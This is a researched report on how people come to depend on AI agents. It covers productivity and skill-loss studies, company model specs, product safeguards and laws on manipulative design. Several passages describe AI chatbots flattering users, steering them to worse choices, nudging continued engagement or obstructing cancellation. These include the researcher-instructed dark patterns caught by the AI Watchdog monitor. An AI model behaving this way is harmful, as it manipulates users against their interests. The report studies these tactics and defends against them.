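The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models far weaker than those of late 2026.

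The developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers' forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly accurate, so their mistake was about the effect of AI. Some said that using AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

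This trial is now out of date as a measure of how useful AI is. The developers who took part also knew their large projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for ten developers from the original trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both margins of error extended to a 9 per cent slowdown.

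METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers avoided working without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent held back some tasks they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at about 6 per cent, or 20 per cent under assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

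The developers' reluctance to work without AI could be a sign of dependence or just good sense. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, and most people would do the same. Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That developer might have preferred the faster option or lost some tolerance for ordinary work.

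People continue to report much larger gains than METR has measured. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

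Personal estimates can also miss time lost by colleagues. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55 per cent of those who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they lost an average of 1.6 hours a week to it.

### Why the gap matters for dependence

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and agents have improved since. The gap between perceived and actual benefit still matters, because people use the benefit they perceive to decide which tasks to hand over, how much to pay and which skills to keep practising.

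Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, but 20, 50 and 80 minutes with an agent. If she judged this correctly, she would do the last task herself and finish in 130 minutes. If she believes the agent always helps, she hands over all three and finishes in 150. She is still half an hour faster than without the agent, so she has little reason to question her choice. But she has lost 20 minutes and given up practice on the one task she would have done faster herself.

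Overestimating the time an agent saves can also make it harder to leave. If an agent saves two hours a week but seems to save six, its user may accept a price rise or a drop in quality that cancels out the real saving, even if switching would take no money or effort. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical and a language model had estimated the salaries.

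Misjudging an agent's benefit is different from being unable to stop using it. Someone who has only misjudged the benefit can time a few tasks with and without the agent and change their habits, whereas a compulsive user might see the same results and keep using the agent anyway.

### Learning with an AI assistant

The best evidence about skill concerns people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

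The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of a possible 27. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although it is about 15 per cent of the total marks.) The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions. The largest gap was in debugging, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

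Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
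| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three ways of working preserved learning, and asking about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than full delegation. However, the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning from the start. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require fewer questions from the user, but they did not test one.

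*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger randomized experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In one, some participants had GPT-5 available for 11 fraction problems while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these, and the other group solved 77 per cent. An earlier experiment found a bigger gap (57 per cent against 74), but its rules for excluding participants probably inflated it. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, although the difference in the later one (10 per cent against 7) could have been due to chance.

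Again, the way people used AI seemed to matter. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had performed similarly on an initial test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not prove that hints protect learning. A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. High school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version that guided them through the work reduced the harm.

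These experiments are better evidence of missed practice than of lost ability. The people who worked alone had just practised on 11 fraction problems, while many of the others had asked for the answers. Each experiment also lasted one short session, so it is unclear whether the effect would grow or fade over a year of work.

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed and self-reported. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought learning with AI tended to be shallower than learning through reading, research and trial and error. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as somebody who had grown up without AI. By contrast, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, of whom 36.9 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Developers also described learning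 new skills with AI. But completing new work does not always mean understanding it. In the Trio experiment, everyone with AI finished both tasks and four people without it did not, yet the AI group knew less afterwards.

### Experts who stop practising

Endoscopists look for growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy, and AI can mark suspicious areas on their screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced Polish endoscopists. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent after it.

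This is consistent with the doctors having become less attentive or less skilled when working without AI. But the researchers did not randomly assign AI use, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Clinics might also have used AI for particular kinds of patients, leaving a different mix for the unassisted procedures.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

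| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the doctors stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, so they showed no lasting gain or loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work.

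The Norwegian result is only weak reassurance for experts. AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error for this group also allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. In both countries the AI only pointed at places to look, and doctors still performed each examination. A coding agent can do the whole task, so someone who delegates everything to it gets less practice than those doctors did.

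### The calculator reply

Even if people lose a skill, they may be right to let it go. Few office workers do long division by hand, and one developer in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) made the comparison with calculators. Shen and Tamkin give a related example, accounting software, which let professionals spend less time calculating and more time finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

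Losing a skill to an agent often does little harm. Suppose the events manager who forgot how to prepare a budget saves 200 hours a year with her agent, and the service is down for two working days a year. If she waits out the outages, she loses 16 hours and is still 184 ahead. Preparing one budget a week by hand to keep up her skill might take more time than that. Unless she values the skill for its own sake, she has little reason to practise it.

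The comparison with calculators works less well when the user must still check the result. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, so its user mainly has to notice a mistyped number. An agent can produce a plausible budget or program with a serious error in it. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to a program each month and four of them contain a serious error. A skilled reviewer who catches three lets one through. If the reviewer's skill declines until they catch only half, two get through. Halving the agent's error rate would bring the number back to one, so better agents can make up for some loss of skill, provided that the remaining errors are no harder to spot. Because reviewers need debugging skill to catch these errors, the weakness in debugging that Shen and Tamkin found is more worrying than forgotten syntax would be.

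Checking an AI agent's work is hardest for people who never learned to do that work themselves. Most adults who use calculators learned some arithmetic first, so they can tell when an answer is ten times too large. A junior developer who has delegated coding to an agent since their first day may not notice comparable errors. They also cannot make an informed choice to give up a skill they never acquired.

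An AI company can also raise its prices, replace the model or close the product, whereas a calculator will work the same way next year. The lost skill hardly matters if the user can switch to a good rival, which may take only a few days. But if every rival has also raised its prices, someone who can still do the work without AI can much more easily refuse to pay.

Finally, people sometimes need a skill immediately. If the agent fails on the day the events manager must submit a bid worth a fifth of her annual income, the two-day average is a poor measure of her risk. A programmer whose payment system breaks at three in the morning, while the agent is offline, cannot learn debugging before the customers wake up. For such rare emergencies, occasional practice can be worthwhile even if the agent does the job better on every ordinary day.

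## Safeguards in products and models

An agent could arrange that occasional practice by, for example, having the events manager set the reserve for cost overruns once a month before it shows her its own figure. Makers can build in safeguards like this by training the model to behave differently, changing the product around it, or no longer judging their success by engagement. Users can install a separate tool that monitors the agent for them. Good training cannot make up for a bad product, because the model doesn't control how many notifications the company sends or whether users can export their notes.

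### Company rules on engagement and reliance

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic dates the document to January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the document, Claude should not flatter people or "foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

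This standard works well for the accountant and the calculator. It is harder to apply to a gradual loss of skill, because the events manager would have endorsed handing over each budget but might still regret the loss a year later. An agent with notes from past sessions could notice that she had stopped correcting its drafts and ask once whether she minded. But the constitution also warns against lecturing, needless caveats and too many check-ins on simple agent tasks, which gives Claude reasons not to ask.

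OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves a similar purpose for ChatGPT and the company's other models. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to allow their use for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites a section called "No other objectives", which commits the models to benefiting the user rather than pursuing revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is important because it means that OpenAI, like Anthropic, accepts long use that helps people, so someone has to decide which use helps. A flat limit on hours would be easier to check but would count a developer's productive afternoon as excessive use.

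The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root rule, while context alone can override a guideline. This affects agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The promise about manipulation covers all of them, but OpenAI only encourages outside developers to adopt some further commitments it makes for ChatGPT, such as disclosing the important rules behind a model's behaviour. A developer might tell the model to end every task by hinting at another, and it is debatable whether that counts as manipulation. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business, but users are less likely to leave over a hint they barely notice.

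In August 2026, OpenAI clarified its principles on relational interactions with teenagers and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. The rewards used in training can conflict with written rules, and the GPT-4o update showed how a new reward can weaken an existing check on flattery.

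### Emotional reliance as a safety risk

OpenAI now also addresses emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it.

With a definition like that, testers can write difficult conversations and count how often the model replies as the clinicians recommend. A good score would show that the model handles those conversations well, but finding out whether users become less dependent requires following them over time. The model can also mistake ordinary warmth for overreliance, and because overreliance is rare, even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms.

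A test for emotional reliance would also miss most of what can go wrong with an agent that does tasks. The accountant who scored high on instrumental dependency and low on relationship dependency would never say anything that sounded like attachment. Testers would need a different kind of conversation, perhaps a simulated year in which a user checks the agent's work less and less and finally writes, "Just send it, I wouldn't know how to do this any more." They could then see whether the agent mentioned the change and whether it kept offering to take over the user's remaining work.

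### Reminders, limits and quiet hours

The product can also act without relying on the model's judgement. The table covers the main options.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A set period of continuous use | Suggests stopping | Interrupts useful work, and misses a user who depends on ten minutes a day |
| Usage limit | A daily or monthly maximum | Blocks use until the limit resets | Encourages people to use up what is left |
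| Quiet hours | The time of day | Holds messages until morning | Delays something urgent |
| Notification budget | Each message the user did not ask for | Sends the most important few and puts the rest in a digest | The agent treats too much as urgent |
| Neutral goodbye | The user says they are leaving | Says goodbye and stops | Leaves out something the user needed |
| Visible memory with export | The user opens the notes | Lets the user read, correct and take them | Few people look, or a rival product can't use the file |
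| Practice before handover | The user delegates a skill they want to keep | Has the user try first | The user types anything to get past it |

The neutral goodbye is the safeguard with the most direct evidence, because most people who received one in the farewell experiments left almost at once. An agent with real news, such as the unclaimed $14 taxi fare, can include it in the goodbye.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, raise the possibility of pop-ups that warn adults after prolonged use and firmer time limits that parents can set for children. They present both as questions for research. Studies of computer warnings suggest how such reminders could fail. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings much less often when they came at a quieter moment than when they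 interrupted another task. People also get used to repeated warnings, though more slowly if the warnings change in appearance. An agent has an advantage over a video feed in timing reminders because its work has natural endings. It could suggest a break once a program passes its tests, before the developer starts the next prompt.

Usage limits can increase use when people see them as an allowance, as Karpathy and Avo did. Letting people carry unused tokens forward would remove the pressure to use them up. A stopping time that the user chooses seems less likely to provoke a last-minute rush.

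Proactive agents also need limits on their own behaviour. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent consider what its user is doing, what the situation means to them and whether this is a good moment to act. For instance, being in a living room may mean something different to users at home than at a friend's. The paper also proposes that users always be able to postpone, change or reject the agent's suggestions. Jung and colleagues have not tested these principles on users, and following them would require an agent to have a lot of information about people's private lives.

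A notification budget requires much less of the agent. Suppose a user allows three unprompted messages a day and exempts cancelled flights. If the agent finds eight things worth mentioning, it sends three and leaves five for an evening digest. Each pointless check-in therefore leaves one fewer message for something useful. The user has to write the exemptions, because a maker who wanted more visits could define almost anything as urgent.

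### Deliberate friction

Asking the events manager for her own figure first is an example of cognitive forcing, in which a system makes people think before they can accept its advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in studies of single decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice more reliably than explanations have. Interfaces that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

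Friction doesn't always work. In a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. A short list of invoices with changed bank details meets that condition, but a forty-page account of how the agent prepared a budget probably doesn't.

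Ten minutes of practice a month would take up two of the 200 hours the agent saves the events manager each year. That seems worthwhile only if she wants to keep the skill, so the agent should ask her before starting the practice. It is unclear whether ten minutes would be enough, because the experiments on cognitive forcing mostly measured the quality of one decision, not what people could still do a year later.

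### AI Watchdog

Companies have little reason to disclose manipulative tactics in their own products, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog to run separately from the chatbot it monitors. An animated dog beside the conversation sleeps when nothing is happening, sits up during a chat and barks when the software detects possible manipulation.

After each exchange, the program sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with definitions of five dark patterns. These are flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human memories or feelings, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. If the model finds one, the program's dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks a question to make the user reconsider. The program leaves the chatbot's reply unchanged. The list comes from the DarkBench test but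 omits its user retention category, so the program does not check for the tactics most directly aimed at keeping people talking.

To test it, the researchers had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies. In one, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups and counted how often participants followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions and flagged manipulative messages.

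| Group | Suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI Watchdog | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would work best. It appeared to work less well, but the difference between the two warnings could easily be chance. The study therefore gives designers little reason to require a reply, though it does not show that doing so makes a warning less effective.

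The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from the hotel choice. Half the people without AI Watchdog chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissable warning. Other results are harder to interpret because flattery can accompany good advice, and people don't benefit from rejecting a sensible suggestion just because AI Watchdog flagged the flattery.

Participants' behaviour changed, but their awareness of manipulation did not measurably rise. Eighty per cent of participants flagged no messages. Those who got live warnings may have seen no point in flagging a message they had already been warned about, but their answers afterwards showed no greater awareness either. Teaching people to recognize manipulation may therefore be less useful than interrupting it.

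The tool also raised too many alerts. In the version with a dismissable warning, it raised about 13 per person, roughly four of them on replies where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Human coders found a dark pattern in only 2 per cent of such replies, so most of those four were probably false alarms. People tolerated the alerts for a session of 30 to 40 minutes, but they might start ignoring them after a month.

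AI Watchdog would need more work before it could protect the user of an agent. It reads only the conversation, so it could not check whether an agent had made a booking. The prototype also sent each exchange to a computer the researchers ran. The team chose an open-weight model so that a later version could run on the user's machine, which would matter a great deal if an agent quotes from private email.

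### Relic and Gumi

Other safeguards control what a system may remember and when it may speak. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes Gumi, a companion character with her own background and routines, and Relic, the software that governs her. Some of Gumi's rules would also suit a task agent, though she is not one. In Verì's view, the design fails if it maximizes engagement, encourages an exclusive relationship or makes users feel guilty after an absence.

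Relic keeps observations about a user's safety separate from Gumi's memories. If it detects a sensitive pattern, a researcher can see the pattern's label, but Gumi receives only an instruction, such as to slow down or send fewer messages. Gumi's shared memory holds things the user has confirmed in their own words. Each entry can have an expiry date and a limit on how often Gumi may bring it up. When a message is scheduled, the system can choose "NO_REPLY" and send nothing.

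An office agent could use the same separation. It might use a note that its user feels low at weekends to avoid sending work on Saturday. The component that recommends weekend trips should never receive that note, especially if the maker earns a commission. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, clues of this kind let the model single out susceptible users.

Verì's evaluation had only two participants, both adults, who used Gumi on Telegram for about a month in the summer of 2026. One was Verì, and the other came from Verì's personal network and gave a weekly interview. Neither showed signs of dependency, so the pilot never tested the rule that Gumi be suspended automatically in such cases. It was not possible to tell from the scheduling records how many unprompted messages Gumi had sent. Some parts of the live system still bypassed Relic's controls.

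The suspension rule could hurt dependent users, who are the most likely to be harmed by a sudden loss, like the users who grieved when Soulmate shut down. A gradual reduction in messages, with an explanation and a person to contact, seems safer.

### What to measure instead of time

A team will struggle to keep a promise to limit reliance if its managers still reward daily visits. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that makers should not count engagement, dependence or maximum automation as success. They point out that an agent looks more capable the more work it takes over from people, even if those people understand less afterwards. They want evaluations to include what users can understand, decide and do over time.

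Three measures would cover much of this for an agent:

- Tasks finished per minute of attention. The maker counts tasks that turned out to be right, and divides them by the time the user spent on instructions, waiting, checking and repairs.
- Regret reported later. A week afterwards, the maker asks a random sample of users whether they wish they had skipped a session or handled it differently.
- Success without the agent. Volunteers occasionally try a few of their usual tasks alone, and the maker compares the results with those from their first month.

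Suppose a maker randomly gives each user one of two versions of an agent. Version A reports its results and stops. Version B ends each session by hinting at something else it has found, and offers to take over whatever the user still does by hand. These invented figures are monthly averages per user.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a visit | 12 | 18 |
| Minutes of attention | 60 | 128 |
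| Tasks finished correctly | 30 | 32 |
| Tasks per minute of attention | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sessions regretted a week later | 1 of 20 | 4 of 32 |
| Usual tasks completed alone | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Version B does much better than version A on an ordinary dashboard. In a thirty-day month, the ratio of daily to monthly users rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and the agent finishes more work. But users spend 68 extra minutes to get two extra tasks done, or 34 minutes per extra task, compared with two minutes per task in version A. They also regret four times as many sessions and can do slightly less without the agent.

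Makers could game these numbers too. An agent can finish more tasks per minute by splitting one task into five, avoiding hard ones or discouraging users from checking its work. Counting errors discovered later would limit the damage from unchecked work. Measuring regret will not catch manipulation that people never notice, which the AI Watchdog results suggest is most of it. A fall in unaided success does no harm if users were glad to give up the skill, so the test should cover only the skills they say they want to keep. Even with these faults, the three measures together would give a team reason to doubt version B.

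### The charge of paternalism

Safeguards can annoy competent adults and hurt vulnerable ones. A developer who is working well doesn't need a pop-up suggesting a break, and a person with nobody else to talk to may take a less warm reply as a rejection.

Manzini and colleagues offer a way to decide which safeguards are justified. They draw on human relationships to derive four values that a relationship with an AI assistant should respect: benefit, personal growth, autonomy and care. These are minimum standards, and beyond them people can decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI, if any. The researchers explicitly do not expect everyone to use an assistant for self-improvement. By this account, a maker should not force the events manager to practise her budgets, but it also should not quietly profit from her forgetting how to do them.

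Many safeguards that look paternalistic give the user more choice. Manzini and colleagues hold that consent requires the capacity to decide, freedom from control by others and enough information. The consultant with the travel agent could not consent to losing 45 minutes of corrections because nobody had told her it would happen, so an export button and an honest warning respect her autonomy. Accepting the terms of service once cannot cover everything an agent might later do, but constant requests for consent would wear people out. A sensible compromise is to ask again when the arrangement changes, for instance when the agent moves from drafting emails to sending them.

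Harder cases arise when a safeguard overrides what the user wants at that moment. Manzini and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal by clicking from those they would have if they were well informed and had time to think. Anthropic uses the same distinction when it refers to reliance that people would endorse on reflection. The danger is that a company will present its own opinion as the user's better judgement. Letting people set their limits in advance avoids most of this risk. A user who decides on Sunday that the agent should stop at ten each night may resent the limit on Wednesday, but she chose it herself and can change it the next morning.

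The objection about abandoning people has more force, because some users have good reason to depend on an agent. Manzini and colleagues describe a visually impaired person who does not sign up for a programme to help them get around the city, because their AI assistant already does this. A usage limit would harm that person. They need the maker to keep the service working and, if it must end, to help them find a replacement. For emotional support, the researchers suggest learning from therapists, who combine friendliness with some distance. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a little distance would not make an agent less helpful to most users, but it did not test this on people in a crisis.

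Manzini and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and most of them worked at Google, which builds such assistants. They acknowledge that some people may turn to an AI because they want something other than a human relationship, in which case the standards of human relationships may fit badly. The care they call for also depends on the company staying in business. If it goes bankrupt, it cannot keep a promise to support its users, but users can still open notes they have already exported.

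## Laws and lawsuits on manipulative and addictive design

A maker can also drop its promises while it is still in business, unless the law requires it to keep them. Most of the new rules concern companion apps, and it is often unclear whether they cover an agent that does work. To test each rule, suppose a woman pays $20 a month for an agent that handles her email and expenses. The agent has a name and keeps notes on her. After she has been away for three days, it messages her to ask how she is feeling, although it has nothing to report. When she tries to cancel, it asks her three times to reconsider and warns that she will lose 214 saved corrections, without mentioning that she could export them.

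### Companion laws in California and New York

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers chatbots that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user might mistake it for a human, and must follow a published protocol when someone expresses thoughts of suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

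New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025) requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law also requires a protocol for suicidal users. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

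The agent in the example resembles an AI companion in some ways. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* includes in its definition systems that remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A message asking how the user is feeling fits the second of these features.

Both states exempt work tools but define the exemption differently. California excludes chatbots that people use solely for purposes such as customer service, research or productivity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. New York has a similar exclusion for employee productivity. It also excludes any system used primarily for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.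 If the woman also talks to her agent about her divorce, she is no longer using it solely for productivity, so California's exemption might not apply. New York's probably would, because she still uses the agent mainly for email and expenses.

*New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, which the law firm Crowell & Moring published before the governor signed the bill, gives the example of a hotel's AI concierge that guests like so much that they keep talking to it and perhaps book a longer stay. The hotel may then face obligations it never expected.

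Even if both laws covered the agent, they would do little to help the woman, because neither restricts messages that try to win back an absent user or regulates cancellation.

### The clause that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 243 went further and would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same clause would have barred chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Another analysis for the California Legislature used Skinner's language to describe the restriction on rewards, calling it a ban on a variable reinforcement schedule. The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots* gives unlockable content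 and personalized reminders as examples of what the ban would have covered.

The enacted law omits the reward clause, and the reason is unclear. A coalition of trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill. A September analysis for the California Legislature describes other late changes that weakened it. Legislators limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and exempted smart speakers and video games. Some supporters withdrew as a result. Industry pressure may also explain why the reward clause was removed, but the groups' opposition to the whole bill is weak evidence of that.

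The clause had its own problems. Read literally, the part on engagement might have stopped an operator from making a chatbot faster or more accurate, since people would then use it more. The part on rewards depended on timing, so a briefing that arrives at seven every morning would probably have been allowed, however much its content varied. An assistant that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others might have been prohibited, even if its maker was trying to make it reliable.

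By July 2026, the California Senate had passed two follow-up bills with no votes against, one to amend SB 243 and the other on children's safety, according to the Assembly committee's analyses of *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) and *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU bans some manipulation by AI systems, with no exemption for productivity tools. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that work below a person's awareness. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

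The ban can cover a technique because of its effect, even if the company did not aim to distort anyone's behaviour. That could matter for tactics that a model learned in training. But the example probably does not meet the ban's condition of significant harm. If the misleading warning kept the woman paying for three more months, she would lose $60. The ban also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up the losses of many users, but it would still have to show that the total was significant harm in the law's sense.

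The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would be easier to apply. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could pursue widespread infringements itself, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities would handle other cases.

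Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes an accompanying blacklist of ten dark patterns, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The agent's three requests to reconsider look like a clear case of such repeated attempts, but its question after three days is harder to classify. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions", and mainly requires companies to let users turn them off.

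Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating someone into staying, even if she bought nothing.

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks an off switch is too weak. The Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. Yet 58 per cent of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in its consultation wanted these features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to bury the switches in confusing settings, as many did with cookie consent. ChatGPT Pulse already had an off switch with a confusing label.

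ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, makes the opposite criticism, calling addictive design a "made-up category". It objects that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, and that a rule against "excessive" use could apply to books and television. ITIF is right that there is no clinical diagnosis, and "excessive" is vague. But Article 10 does not depend on anyone being addicted, because a company can mislead a customer about cancellation whether or not she uses its product too much.

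### China

China's rules on human-like AI come closest to regulating dependence itself. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the final measures on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July.

Under China's draft rules of December 2025, companies would have to ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and build systems to assess users' emotions and recognize growing dependence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* adds that emotional companion services would have to offer an easy exit and could not use design to trap people. The measures now in force may differ in detail.

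The draft applied to human-like AI that engages in "emotional interaction". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, noted that this could mean only companion apps or virtually all chatbots. The maker of an agent that only files expenses could argue strongly that it falls outside the definition, but the maker in the example weakened its case by having the agent ask about feelings. If the draft did apply, the agent could not obstruct cancellation, but a woman who uses it for ten minutes a day would never see the two-hour reminder. Detecting her dependence would also require the maker to analyse her emotions, which is a large intrusion for an uncertain benefit.

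### What consumer-protection law adds

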